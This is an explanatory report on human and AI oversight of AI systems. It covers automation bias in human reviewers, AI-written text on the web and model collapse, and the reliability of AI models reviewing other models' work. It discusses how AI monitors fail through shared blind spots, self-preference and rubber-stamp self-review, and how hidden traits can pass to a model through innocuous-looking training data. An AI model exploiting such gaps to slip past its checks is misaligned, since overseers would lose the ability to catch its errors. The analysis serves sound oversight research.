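One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise partway through a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but only studies that follow reviewers over time could show whether it fails.

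### What the critics would do instead

Green would put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the oversight. Before adopting an algorithm that people are meant to supervise, a public agency would have to test whether they can supervise it, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the professionals who would use it. It would keep monitoring them afterwards. The agency could not adopt the algorithm unless the tests showed that it improved people's decisions.

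An employer can run a similar test by planting known errors in AI output and counting how many the reviewers find, which is one of the methods Mitchell and colleagues recommend. A precise estimate requires many planted errors. If a reviewer finds 12 out of 20, the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. With 120 out of 200, it narrows to about 53% to 67%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, and staff may reasonably dislike the surveillance.

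A different remedy is to move oversight from single outputs to institutions. Under Green's proposal, an agency would publish its reasons for wanting an algorithm, and the public or an elected body would have to approve them. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. A council can reject a system altogether, which an official who handles one case at a time cannot do. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people it affects. For example, a professional who gets a confident answer from an AI system may no longer ask a colleague. Even with council approval and good working relationships, somebody still has to check a particular invoice to find that it gives the wrong month.

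Mitchell and colleagues put more effort into redesigning the tools and the job around the reviewer. Their suggestions include:

- asking reviewers to record their own answer before they see the agent's;
- presenting related changes together, after automatic checks have dealt with whatever needs no judgement;
- giving the review to someone who does not benefit from approval;
- dropping targets that reward people for approving more work.

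For the invoice function, a form could ask the reviewer how the software should read 03/04/2026 and then show the result. A reviewer who has just typed "3 April" is likely to notice if the result is "4 March". This takes time, and early evidence suggests that people dislike tools that make them less reliant on AI.

The most radical remedy is to remove the reviewer where the machine does better alone. Green accepts this for some decisions, depending on how much individual judgement they need and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests:

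| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

Only one of the four cells favours automation, so by his argument the machine should be removed more often than the reviewer. Where full automation is justified, it also makes responsibility clearer, because without a reviewer to blame, attention turns to the people who chose the system.

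### Improving a weak safeguard, and keeping the power to stop

People can accept much of this criticism and still defend human review. A reviewer who catches only 30% of errors and rarely spoils correct work is still better than no reviewer, if nothing else would catch those errors. Review may also improve. Green says how much it can improve is an open question, and cites studies in which people did better after first making a preliminary decision of their own. He also rejects simply letting the algorithms run without human oversight.

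But he doubts that better training and design can solve the whole problem, because training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. He adds that even a perfect reviewer would make an unjust system look more acceptable. A defender of human review can answer that whether a police force should use facial recognition at all is a separate question, and that if it should, it needs careful reviewers.

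Defenders also reply that review does more than catch errors. If nobody notices the fault in the invoice function until a customer complains, somebody has to switch the function off, find the affected invoices and correct them. The reviewer who missed the error can still do this, but only with the authority to stop the system and enough knowledge of it to know what to undo. A company that removes its reviewers to save money may lose both. This is one reason for the stop button in Article 14 of the AI Act.

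Critics can respond that a company needs only a few people with the power to stop the system, without having to approve every output. That works if those people understand the system well enough to recognise trouble, a skill they may have learned by reviewing its work.

Human intervention can also make matters worse. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, which Elish also discusses, misleading instruments led the operators to believe that there was too much water in the system. They shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and part of the reactor core melted. On Flight 447, the emergency began when the autopilot disconnected. An invoicing department is in a much easier position because it can hold its invoices until Monday while someone finds out what is wrong.

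## How closely does real training resemble the closed loop?

In the experiments that produced collapse, each model learned only from the output of the model before it. Commercial developers train on a mixture of old and new web pages, books, licensed archives and text they generate for training. How close this comes to a closed loop depends on how much AI text is online, how much of it gets into training, and whether people keep publishing material they wrote themselves.

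### How much of the web AI has written

Published estimates run from 10% to 50%, largely because researchers have counted different things.

The lowest figure comes from the Pew Research Center. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector called Open Pangram on English-language pages sampled from Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive that AI developers use for training. In the July 2026 sample of 10,000 pages, 10% showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Many pages in the sample predated ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among pages dated later, the share was 35%.

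The two figures are consistent if about 29% of all the pages date from after the release, since 35% of 29% is roughly 10%. That assumes the dated pages are typical, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset of the web.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at new pages. For the 33 months up to May 2025, they took the earliest copy of each page in the Internet Archive and tested its longest paragraph for AI writing. By mid-2025, AI had written or helped to write about 35% of newly published English-language sites.

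The highest figure comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, for which the marketing agency Graphite tested 55,400 English articles and listicles. AI had written most of the text in 36% of those published a year after ChatGPT's launch, and in about 50% from early 2025 onwards. Articles of this kind are a cheap way to attract search traffic, so they probably contain more AI text than, for example, business contact pages. Graphite suspects that the share stopped growing because AI articles do badly in search results. A 50% share is well below the 90% that a 2022 Europol report had predicted for 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

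AI text's share of the whole web can keep rising after its share of new articles has levelled off, because new pages add to the old ones. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of all crawlable pages, in any language, contained AI text in August 2026. The figure had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

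| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles, early 2026 | About 50% (mostly AI-written) |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | 24% |
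| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with enough text, August 2026 | 33% |

The first and last rows are hard to reconcile. Both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, a month apart, yet one figure is three times the other. Part of the gap is detector error. If a detector flags a share f of all pages, wrongly flags a share a of the human ones and finds a share s of the AI ones, the true share is

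(f − a)/(s − a).

Open Pangram flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, and Visokay and colleagues estimated that it detects about 72% of fully AI-written English text. Correcting for both rates raises Pew's 10% to 13%, which closes little of the gap. Visokay and colleagues also dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login pages, which removed about four in ten pages. They set the detector's threshold by a different rule, under which it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. The published figures don't show how much each choice contributes to the gap, so the share of English pages with AI text could be from a tenth to a third.

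All these samples miss a lot of writing behind paywalls and logins, much of it presumably by people. AI text is also less common on well-connected sites. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6% of pages from the few hundred best connected sites, compared with 27.5% of pages from the least connected, such as those of hair salons and roofing contractors. A developer who favours well-known sites will therefore collect less of it.

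### What AI text has changed so far

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether six commonly feared effects of AI text rose and fell with the monthly share of AI pages, and found that two did.

| Predicted effect | Correlation with the AI share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pages become more alike in meaning | 0.47 | Found |
| Writing becomes more cheerful | 0.56 | Found |
| False claims become more common | −0.19 | Not found |
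| Pages link less to other sites | −0.12 | Not found |
| Text becomes longer and emptier | −0.02 | Not found |
| Writing styles become more uniform | 0.24 | Not found |

With only 33 months of data, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on style, which 83% of the Americans surveyed believed in. The result on accuracy is weaker still, because fifty fact-checkers each examined claims from only five articles. That is fewer than eight articles a month, too few to rule out a gradual rise in errors.

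The loss of variety matters most for training. AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were. This figure compares human and machine writing rather than successive models, so it doesn't measure model collapse. But a model trained on such pages learns from a narrower range of ideas than one trained on the same number of human pages.

### What gets through the filters

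Developers filter web text before they train on it, but mostly for quality rather than human authorship. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran an AI detector on two large public training collections, FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, after their makers had filtered them. The estimated probability of AI authorship was flat until ChatGPT's release and then rose sharply. The researchers had excluded the text that Nemotron-CC's makers deliberately generated, so the rise came from ordinary web pages. Meanwhile, the average educational value score from FineWeb-Edu's filter hardly changed, which suggests that AI pages can score about as well as human ones.

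Filters do better against obvious nonsense. Some website owners use a tool called Nepenthes to trap AI crawlers in a maze of automatically generated gibberish. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that FineWeb's filtering steps let through 3% of such pages. One such page reached the released collection, with text such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". A language filter had classified it as English with 98.5% confidence.

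Developers know where the text they generate themselves came from and can choose what goes into it. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) studies one popular method, in which a model rewrites existing web pages in a set format, such as a tutorial. The model can introduce mistakes, but most of the information still comes from the original page, so this method is quite unlike a closed loop.

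### Buying human text

Developers also pay for human writing. OpenAI made a deal in 2024 with Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*). Reddit, a large network of discussion forums, has earned $36 million in a quarter from licensing its data, compared with $549 million from advertising, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

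ISBNdb, a book database company, now buys second-hand books for AI developers, according to a 404 Media investigation summarised in *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 article by the Chinese trade publication TMTPost. Orders range from 1,000 to a million copies, and the buyers show no interest in subject or author. Workers cut off the spines, scan the pages and destroy what is left. ISBNdb advertises that books printed before 2022 are guaranteed to be free of AI text.

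Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books in a similar programme, Project Panama. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that scanning lawfully bought books for training was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. Whether or not developers worry about collapse, the ruling gives them a legal reason to buy paper books, and the fact that books are well edited gives them another. So the purchases show that developers value human text, but they are poor evidence that AI text has damaged any model.

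Outsiders can't tell what share of a current frontier model's training data is machine-written, or how much of that was included deliberately, because the leading laboratories no longer say what they train on. Han and colleagues point out that Meta's first LLaMA model was among the last major models whose makers openly listed sources such as Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow.

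Public training data looks much more like accumulation than replacement. FineWeb-Edu, for example, contains pages going back to 2013, most of which people must have written, and each new crawl adds more human pages along with the AI ones. The AI text comes from many different models, and people have often edited or selected it before publishing. These conditions make a rapid collapse of the kind seen in the laboratory unlikely, but accumulation does not fully prevent a slow loss of rare material.

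### Rising scores and rare cases

Models' performance has improved quickly, which suggests that AI text on the web is not already ruining them. The best agent's success rate on the Remote Labor Index, for example, rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year. Models released in 2026 have very probably learned from web pages written well after ChatGPT appeared, so any harm from AI text has been smaller than the gains from everything else developers changed.

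Leaked test questions are unlikely to have inflated these scores. In the Remote Labor Index, people judge finished work, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* found text overlapping with its benchmarks in at most 0.057% of rewritten documents.

The scores are much weaker evidence about rare cases. Suppose that 99% of the questions in a test are common and 1% are rare. A new model answers 90% of the common ones correctly, up from 80%, but only 10% of the rare ones, down from 50%. Its average still rises from 79.7% to 89.2%. The new model is better for most users, but someone who asks about an obscure disease or an unusual invoice format may be worse off.

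*SynthSentry* (2026) argues for tests that are sensitive to the tail of the distribution, because collapse removes the tail, while average-case measures are better suited to detecting evenly spread damage. The paper also notes that a model can stay fluent after it starts getting facts wrong, so fluent writing is weak evidence of accuracy.

An overall score can also hide trends by year. Thomas and colleagues split two benchmarks by the year of the material and tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both versions got worse at predicting citations as the scientific papers became more recent, and better at answering questions about news as the news became more recent. These trends may have nothing to do with AI text.

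### Are people publishing less?

Keeping old text is not enough if the world changes. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small model on each year's web pages and found that it predicted text from distant years worse than text from nearby ones. Predictions worsened more when a model trained on older pages had to predict newer ones than the other way round, and every model in use has to handle text newer than its training data. A developer who avoided AI text by stopping at 2022 would therefore have a model that predicts newer text less well.

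Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in Axios's *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) that models are smart because of information people put on the web without AI's help. The worry is that people who can ask a chatbot will stop posting such information. Researchers first looked for this on Stack Overflow, because a programmer's question there used to produce a public answer that people and models could learn from.

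del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, compared the site with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Activity on Stack Overflow fell relative to all of them. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) gives the size of that fall as 25% within six months and says that the largest drops were in the most widely used programming languages.

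Since then, the site has almost stopped receiving questions. PPC Land published these totals from Stack Overflow's own database:

| Year | New questions | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 | |

The site received 1,442 questions in July 2026, down from a monthly peak of 207,204 in March 2014. It was already shrinking before ChatGPT, partly because newcomers found its moderators hostile. Yearly questions fell 28% between 2020 and 2022, or about 15% a year, but the decline was far faster after that.

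Some researchers are reassured by which questions disappeared. Han and colleagues classified a sample of questions about the programming language Python. Advanced ones rose from 15% of the total at ChatGPT's release to 54% three years later, while basic ones fell to 7%. The decline in easy questions was concentrated in popular topics, on which models had plenty of training data. Knowledge at Wharton describes an early study by Sharma and Li, which found that questions on existing topics fell by 13.4% after the launch, while those combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. If chatbots had taken over only the repetitive questions, models would lose little, because training on a hundredth question about loops barely improves them.

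That was a reasonable reading in 2023, but hard, unusual questions have since declined too, though more slowly than easy ones. In July 2026 the whole site received fewer questions than Sharma and Li's monthly increase in new combinations alone. If the Python figures hold for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from roughly 200,000 in 2022 to fewer than 60,000 in 2025, even as their share of all questions rose.

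Stack Overflow may be an extreme case. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 advice communities on Reddit, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts to the advice communities rose by about 5% relative to the hobby communities. The estimate is uncertain, but it rules out a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

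Ibrahim and Zaki also tested whether AI-written posts could have hidden a fall in human ones. By 2024–25, the AI share of posts had grown only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones, probably too little to mask the 8% decline that an earlier study of Reddit reported. The comments showed no such rise, although neither of the two detectors could reliably recognise replies from some of the models.

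They also ran their analysis on 66 dates before ChatGPT and found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because different kinds of community were already growing and shrinking at different rates. This is a good reason to distrust small changes on any one site, but it can't explain the 92% fall in Stack Overflow's yearly questions between 2022 and 2025.

Programmers now ask AI coding assistants in private much of what they used to ask in public. The companies that run these assistants see the questions, the code and whether the user accepted the answer, and some train on these records. Other developers and the public see none of it. Stack Overflow was useful because several experts corrected one another's answers in public, which usually doesn't happen in a private exchange. So a few large companies may still have a steady supply of human data while everyone else's runs out.

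### How to recognise collapse in a deployed model

*Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026), which reanalyses results from the language-model experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, notes that error on real text kept out of training rose sharply within one generation and then levelled off. A developer could look for this warning sign in its commercial models, but would need to check rare material separately.

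A developer could test for early collapse, the loss of rare cases, by setting aside recent text known to be written by people, grouping its contents by how often similar items appear in the training data, and measuring how well each new model predicts each group. If early collapse were happening, error on the rare groups would grow from one model to the next, even if error on the common groups kept falling. The developer should run this test before post-training, which can narrow a model's answers for reasons unrelated to AI text in the pretraining data.

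Even then, the cause might be something else, such as a smaller model or a stricter filter. To find out, the developer could train two models in the same way on equal amounts of data, one with the AI-written web pages and one with human-written pages in their place. If only the first model loses the rare cases, and it recovers them when the human-written pages return, the AI text is the cause.

Outsiders can run a weaker version of this test by keeping a private list of rare facts and formats, such as an invoice dated 3.IV.2026, and trying it on every new model. One model failing on an item that its predecessor handled would mean little. But if models from several companies began failing on the same kinds of items over several releases while their average scores kept rising, that would be hard to explain except by a shared loss in the data.

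## Can one AI system be trusted to check another's work?

Models that have lost the same rare cases are poor at checking one another's work. If neither of two models ever learned to read the date 3.IV.2026, the second will not catch the first's misreading. A company that uses one model to review another's work needs to know how often the two make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes also matter for training, because a reviewing model may be used to select the outputs that the next model learns from.

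### When review leaves the training data unchanged

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, analyse a model that writes code, reviews it and then trains on whatever it approved. Suppose the model writes two versions of the invoice function. Version A reads 03/04/2026 correctly as 3 April and makes up 60% of the output. Version B reads it as 4 March and makes up the other 40%. If the reviewer accepts A with probability a and B with probability b, A's share of the next training set is

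0.6a / (0.6a + 0.4b).

Here is the result for four different reviewers:

| Reviewer | Accepts A | Accepts B | A's share of the next training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually spots the date error | 90% | 30% | 82% |
| Lenient, cannot tell A from B | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| Strict, cannot tell A from B | 25% | 25% | 60% |
| Favours the American convention | 60% | 90% | 50% |

Only the ratio of a to b matters. The next model learns from the same mixture of code as it would have without review, even though the strict reviewer looks careful because it throws away three-quarters of the code. The last reviewer makes the mixture worse.

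Song and colleagues prove that if a reviewer is equally likely to accept every program the model tends to write for a task, training on the accepted programs is mathematically identical to training on all of them. A reviewer's ability to reject gibberish therefore doesn't help once the model has stopped writing it.

The algebra applies to any reviewer, including an outside one. A compiler accepts both versions of the invoice function, so it would also leave A's share at 60%. Song and colleagues are concerned with a difference that appears over several rounds. A compiler applies the same rule however bad the code gets, but when a model reviews its own code, its standard changes every time it is retrained. If it starts to write version B more often, it may also come to rate version B as normal.

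They also prove a more encouraging result. Suppose the AI reviewer's chance of accepting any given program is always within ε of a trusted outside reviewer's, and the outside reviewer would accept at least a share z of what the model writes. Then the training mixtures that the two reviewers produce differ by at most ε/z. With ε at 5% and z at 50%, at most a tenth of the mixture differs. If the model deteriorates until the outside reviewer would accept only 10% of its output, up to half the mixture could differ with the same ε. An unchanged AI reviewer can therefore become inadequate because the work it reviews has got worse.

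### Five rounds of training on reviewed code

Song and colleagues tested these ideas on four small code models with 1.1 billion to 7 billion weights. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of the programs, and the team fine-tuned the next model on those.

One arrangement had no filter, another kept only programs that Python could compile, and a third rejected very short or repetitive ones. For self-review, the model wrote 20,000 programs and scored them, and the team kept the top-scoring quarter. One scoring method compared the probabilities that the model gave to "good" and "bad" as labels for its own code. The other used perplexity, which favoured the programs that were most predictable to the model.

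The main test was HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems. The scores below are the share of problems solved at the first attempt, and the last column uses the good-or-bad method:

| Model | Before | No review | Compile check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 0.171 | 0.073 | 0.079 | 0.104 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 0.274 | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.122 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.372 | 0.043 | 0.098 | 0.122 |
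| Code Llama-7B | 0.287 | 0.134 | 0.171 | 0.159 |

Every model got worse under every arrangement, but self-review did best on this test for three of the four models. That result fits poorly with the paper's recommendation of outside checks.

That ranking is fragile, though. On Qwen2.5-Coder, scores of 0.098 and 0.122 correspond to about 16 and 20 solved problems, and the results appear to come from one training run per arrangement. The order was different one round earlier, when the compile check scored 0.134, no review 0.128 and self-review 0.085. On MBPP+, a second set of beginners' problems, self-review was not the best policy for any of the models, and no review was best for two of them. Self-review also had more candidates to choose from, since the compile check needed only 5,568 programs to find its 5,000.

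Another test suggests that the results are noisy. The team randomly reversed some of the compile check's decisions, which ought to make it less useful. With no decisions reversed, the final model kept 23% of its original score on HumanEval, the older version of the main test. With 5%, 10% and 20% reversed, it kept 4%, 18% and 26%.

The compile check had a clearer effect on the training data. In Qwen2.5-Coder's fifth round, it raised the share of accepted code that ran from 33.4% with no review to 89.8%. With self-review the share was 32.0%, even though self-review had discarded three out of four programs. But these figures seem to overstate how much code ran. In the team's detailed breakdown of a similar test, the pass rate includes programs that stopped because Python could not import a library, and only 4% to 12% ran without any error.

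Song and colleagues call the good-or-bad method a rubber stamp and say its acceptance scores rose while the code got worse. Their tables do not show this rise, because the filter always kept exactly a quarter of the programs. The theorem is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence that self-review failed in the way the theorem describes.

Song and colleagues also did not test human review. They call the compile and repetition checks "human-style" because the rules do not depend on the model, but acknowledge that the checks are automatic proxies. A programmer would reject many programs that compile. Adding a small amount of outside data did not prevent the decline either. In a side experiment, a model kept 36% of its original score with no filter, 25% with a filter that ran the code, and 18% when the filtered set also included 5% fresh, verified code. Shumailov and colleagues had more success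 when they kept 10% of the original text, so the effect of a small supply of good data evidently varies a lot between setups.

### Do models favour their own output?

A model might also mark its own work too generously. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues reported that leading language models could recognise their own summaries and favoured them. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), the models better at recognising their own text favoured it more strongly, and further training could increase both the recognition and the favouritism.

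*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found the same tendency in models that judge descriptions of images. All the models tested favoured their own descriptions, although GPT-4o did so only slightly.

A model that gives its own work a high mark is not necessarily biased, because the work may deserve it. Bias is also hard to identify in many studies because a model that has answered a question wrongly probably finds the question hard, so it may be bad at judging anybody's answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a control designed to separate bias from the effect of hard questions.

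Suppose a model chooses its own wrong answers over correct ones 40% of the time. The researchers then replace its answers with another model's wrong answers to the same questions. If it chooses those 35% of the time, only five percentage points are self-preference, and the other 35 are confusion about the questions.

The team reran four earlier studies this way, with 16 models and nine datasets, and only about half the cases of self-preference remained statistically significant. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, voted for its own worse answers 43.5% of the time on one set of open-ended tasks, 22.9 percentage points more often than it voted for equally poor answers from other models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers to reading questions 33.5% of the time, but it voted for other models' wrong answers even more often.

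The remedy depends on why a reviewer approved a wrong answer. Using a different model as the reviewer can remove self-preference, but it will not help with a question that is hard for both models.

A different model may also share the first one's taste. Laurito and colleagues (2025) gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one by a person and one by a model. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose GPT-4's 36% of the time. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the results to test whether each model had an extra preference for its own writing. The estimate was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6), so the extra preference may not exist. The study would very probably have detected one of five points.

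Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the result affects his business, but he used public data that others can check. The five models are old. If newer ones behave similarly, a developer who uses an AI judge to select training text may discard good human writing, whichever company made the judge.

Models may score others from the same family more leniently. Żatuchin cites two 2026 studies in which judges raised related models' scores by roughly 3 to 12 points, even though they never scored their own work. In his own data, the two related models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, showed no such effect. Another study in his survey found that eight of 20 judges favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Because the bias can go in either direction, a developer should measure it for the particular pair of models it plans to use.

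### Different models, same mistakes

Two models can judge each other fairly and still share blind spots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models chose the same wrong answer in multiple-choice tests. One collection covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. In a larger collection of 349 models, mostly answering questions with ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by chance.

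A reviewing model catches fewer errors when it tends to make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose the reviewer answers each question itself and approves the first model's answer if the two match. On the questions that the first model gets wrong, the reviewer is also wrong half the time. If its wrong answers were random, it would approve about 17% of the first model's errors. If the two models give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, it approves 30%.

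A model that checks answers against its own also rejects a correct answer whenever its own is wrong. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. A company that uses a cheap older model to check an expensive new one may therefore underrate its best work.

Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Pairing these models would therefore have given a buyer almost no independence.

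The random baseline makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people who both got a question wrong would agree more than a third of the time. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, because accurate models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. This could explain part of the pattern among the best models. The study still shows that coming from different companies is poor evidence that two models' errors are independent. But it did not compare the models with pairs of human experts, so it cannot establish that people's errors are more independent than the models'.

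Adding more AI reviewers does not solve the problem of shared blind spots. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss only 2.7% of errors (0.3³). But if 20% of errors fall into a blind spot that all three share, they jointly miss slightly more than 20%, and more reviewers with the same blind spot would barely lower that figure. A person who catches half of the errors in the blind spot would catch more of the remaining errors than any number of additional similar models.

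Models may also become more alike over time. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) considered a case in which several companies each train models on private data, shared public data and a common pool of text from everybody's models. The pool can help models learn about data they were not trained on. For example, if one company owns a collection of Japanese invoices, its competitors' models could learn something about them from text its model puts online. But Vu and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments with language models, that this exchange can also make the models perform more alike on shared tasks. They did not measure how well the models could check one another. Still, a developer who established a year ago that two models made different mistakes should probably test them again.

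### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

The errors described so far were visible to a reviewer with the right knowledge. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case where even a perfect reader might see nothing wrong. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their setup. The researchers told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. The data never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes began to answer like the teacher, with replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

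Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open Qwen model. Other researchers later reproduced it in a Gemma model. The effect mostly depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, so it is mainly a risk when developers train a model on output from another model with the same base, as they often do.

A human reviewer would miss this too. Even after reading every sequence, they would see only numbers and have no reason to reject any of them. A love of cats is harmless, but a reviewer would be just as unlikely to spot a bad habit passed on the same way.

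Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If so, the risk depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders cannot easily tell what happened in the GPT models.

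A developer can keep records of which model produced the data, avoid training a model on output from a close relative with known faults, and test how the trained model behaves. These measures, rather than a better reader, are the right remedy. Testing works even if nobody understands how the trait passed between the models.

### The case for AI reviewers

Despite these weaknesses, AI reviewers may be much better than the realistic alternative, which is often no review. OpenAI's coding agent Codex opened more than 400,000 pull requests on GitHub within two months of its release, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). People cannot review that much code properly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research showing that many AI-written pull requests get no review. For these, an AI reviewer that catches even a third of the errors is a clear improvement, as long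 as it does not raise too many false alarms.

An AI reviewer can start as soon as the code arrives, read every line and give the fiftieth request as much scrutiny as the first. Each extra review costs little compared with an engineer's time, so a company can run checks it would never pay people to do, such as reviewing each change five times with a different question each time.

The largest set of measurements comes from Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*. They collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects on GitHub, covering 2022 to November 2025. AI agents started 56% of the conversations, although the team included only projects that already used AI reviewers a good deal. Here is how the two kinds of reviewer compared:

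| | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that developers adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Main subjects of comments | Over 95% on defects or improving the code | Also tests, questions about the code's purpose, and sharing knowledge |
| Effect of adopted suggestions | Larger increases in the code's size and complexity | Smaller increases |

An adoption rate of one in six does not show that the other five suggestions were wrong. Developers may ignore a correct suggestion from a program more readily than one from a colleague who can block the change. Even at that rate, the suggestions may be worthwhile if dismissing a bad one takes a few seconds and an adopted one prevents a failure. But developers may also have adopted some suggestions that made the code worse. The study measured what developers did with the suggestions, so it cannot give a catch rate for either kind of reviewer.

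The difference in what human and AI reviewers comment on may matter more. A human is more likely to ask what a piece of code is for. Someone reviewing the invoice function might ask which countries the customers are in, and the answer would expose the date error. An AI reviewer can ask the same question if the company instructs it to, but 85% to 87% of the conversations that AI agents started ended after their first comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* also cites research in which reviews of agents' pull requests focused more on style than on deeper problems.

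Almost all of the AI reviews that Zhong and colleagues collected were of code submitted by people. The case for AI review is easiest to make here, because the AI system is fairly independent of the code's author. Only 928 conversations involved an agent reviewing code submitted by an agent, and in 94% of those it was reviewing its own code, so developers who believed they had added a second opinion often had not.

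Consistency is limited evidence that an AI reviewer can be trusted. In the choices between human and AI descriptions that Żatuchin reanalysed, the model's choice often depended on the order of the two texts. In a typical run, it chose the same position, first or second, for about 40% of the items, regardless of which text was there. A developer can easily detect this problem by presenting each pair in both orders, then keep the verdicts that agree and send the others to a person. But an AI reviewer that misses the same error every time will still pass a consistency test.

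The published figures lag behind the technology. Zhong and colleagues' data ends in November 2025, and the models that Song and colleagues trained were tiny. Reviewers built on late-2026 models are probably much better at finding faults. But greater accuracy does not by itself make their mistakes more independent. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the more accurate models shared more errors.

### When a model counts as an outside check

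A second model can serve as an outside check, but so can a second copy of the same model, depending on what it uses to reach its verdict. Consider four ways to check the invoice function:

- The model that wrote the function rereads it and decides whether it looks right. This is a self-check.
- A new copy of the same model does so without seeing the original conversation. This may catch a slip, but the copy has learned the same date conventions, so it is still close to a self-check.
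- Another company's model reads the function. This is partly an outside check, and how far it is one depends on how many errors the two models share.
- Any of these models runs the function on a hundred real invoices and compares the results with the accounts department's records. This is an outside check, because the records determine whether the function passes.

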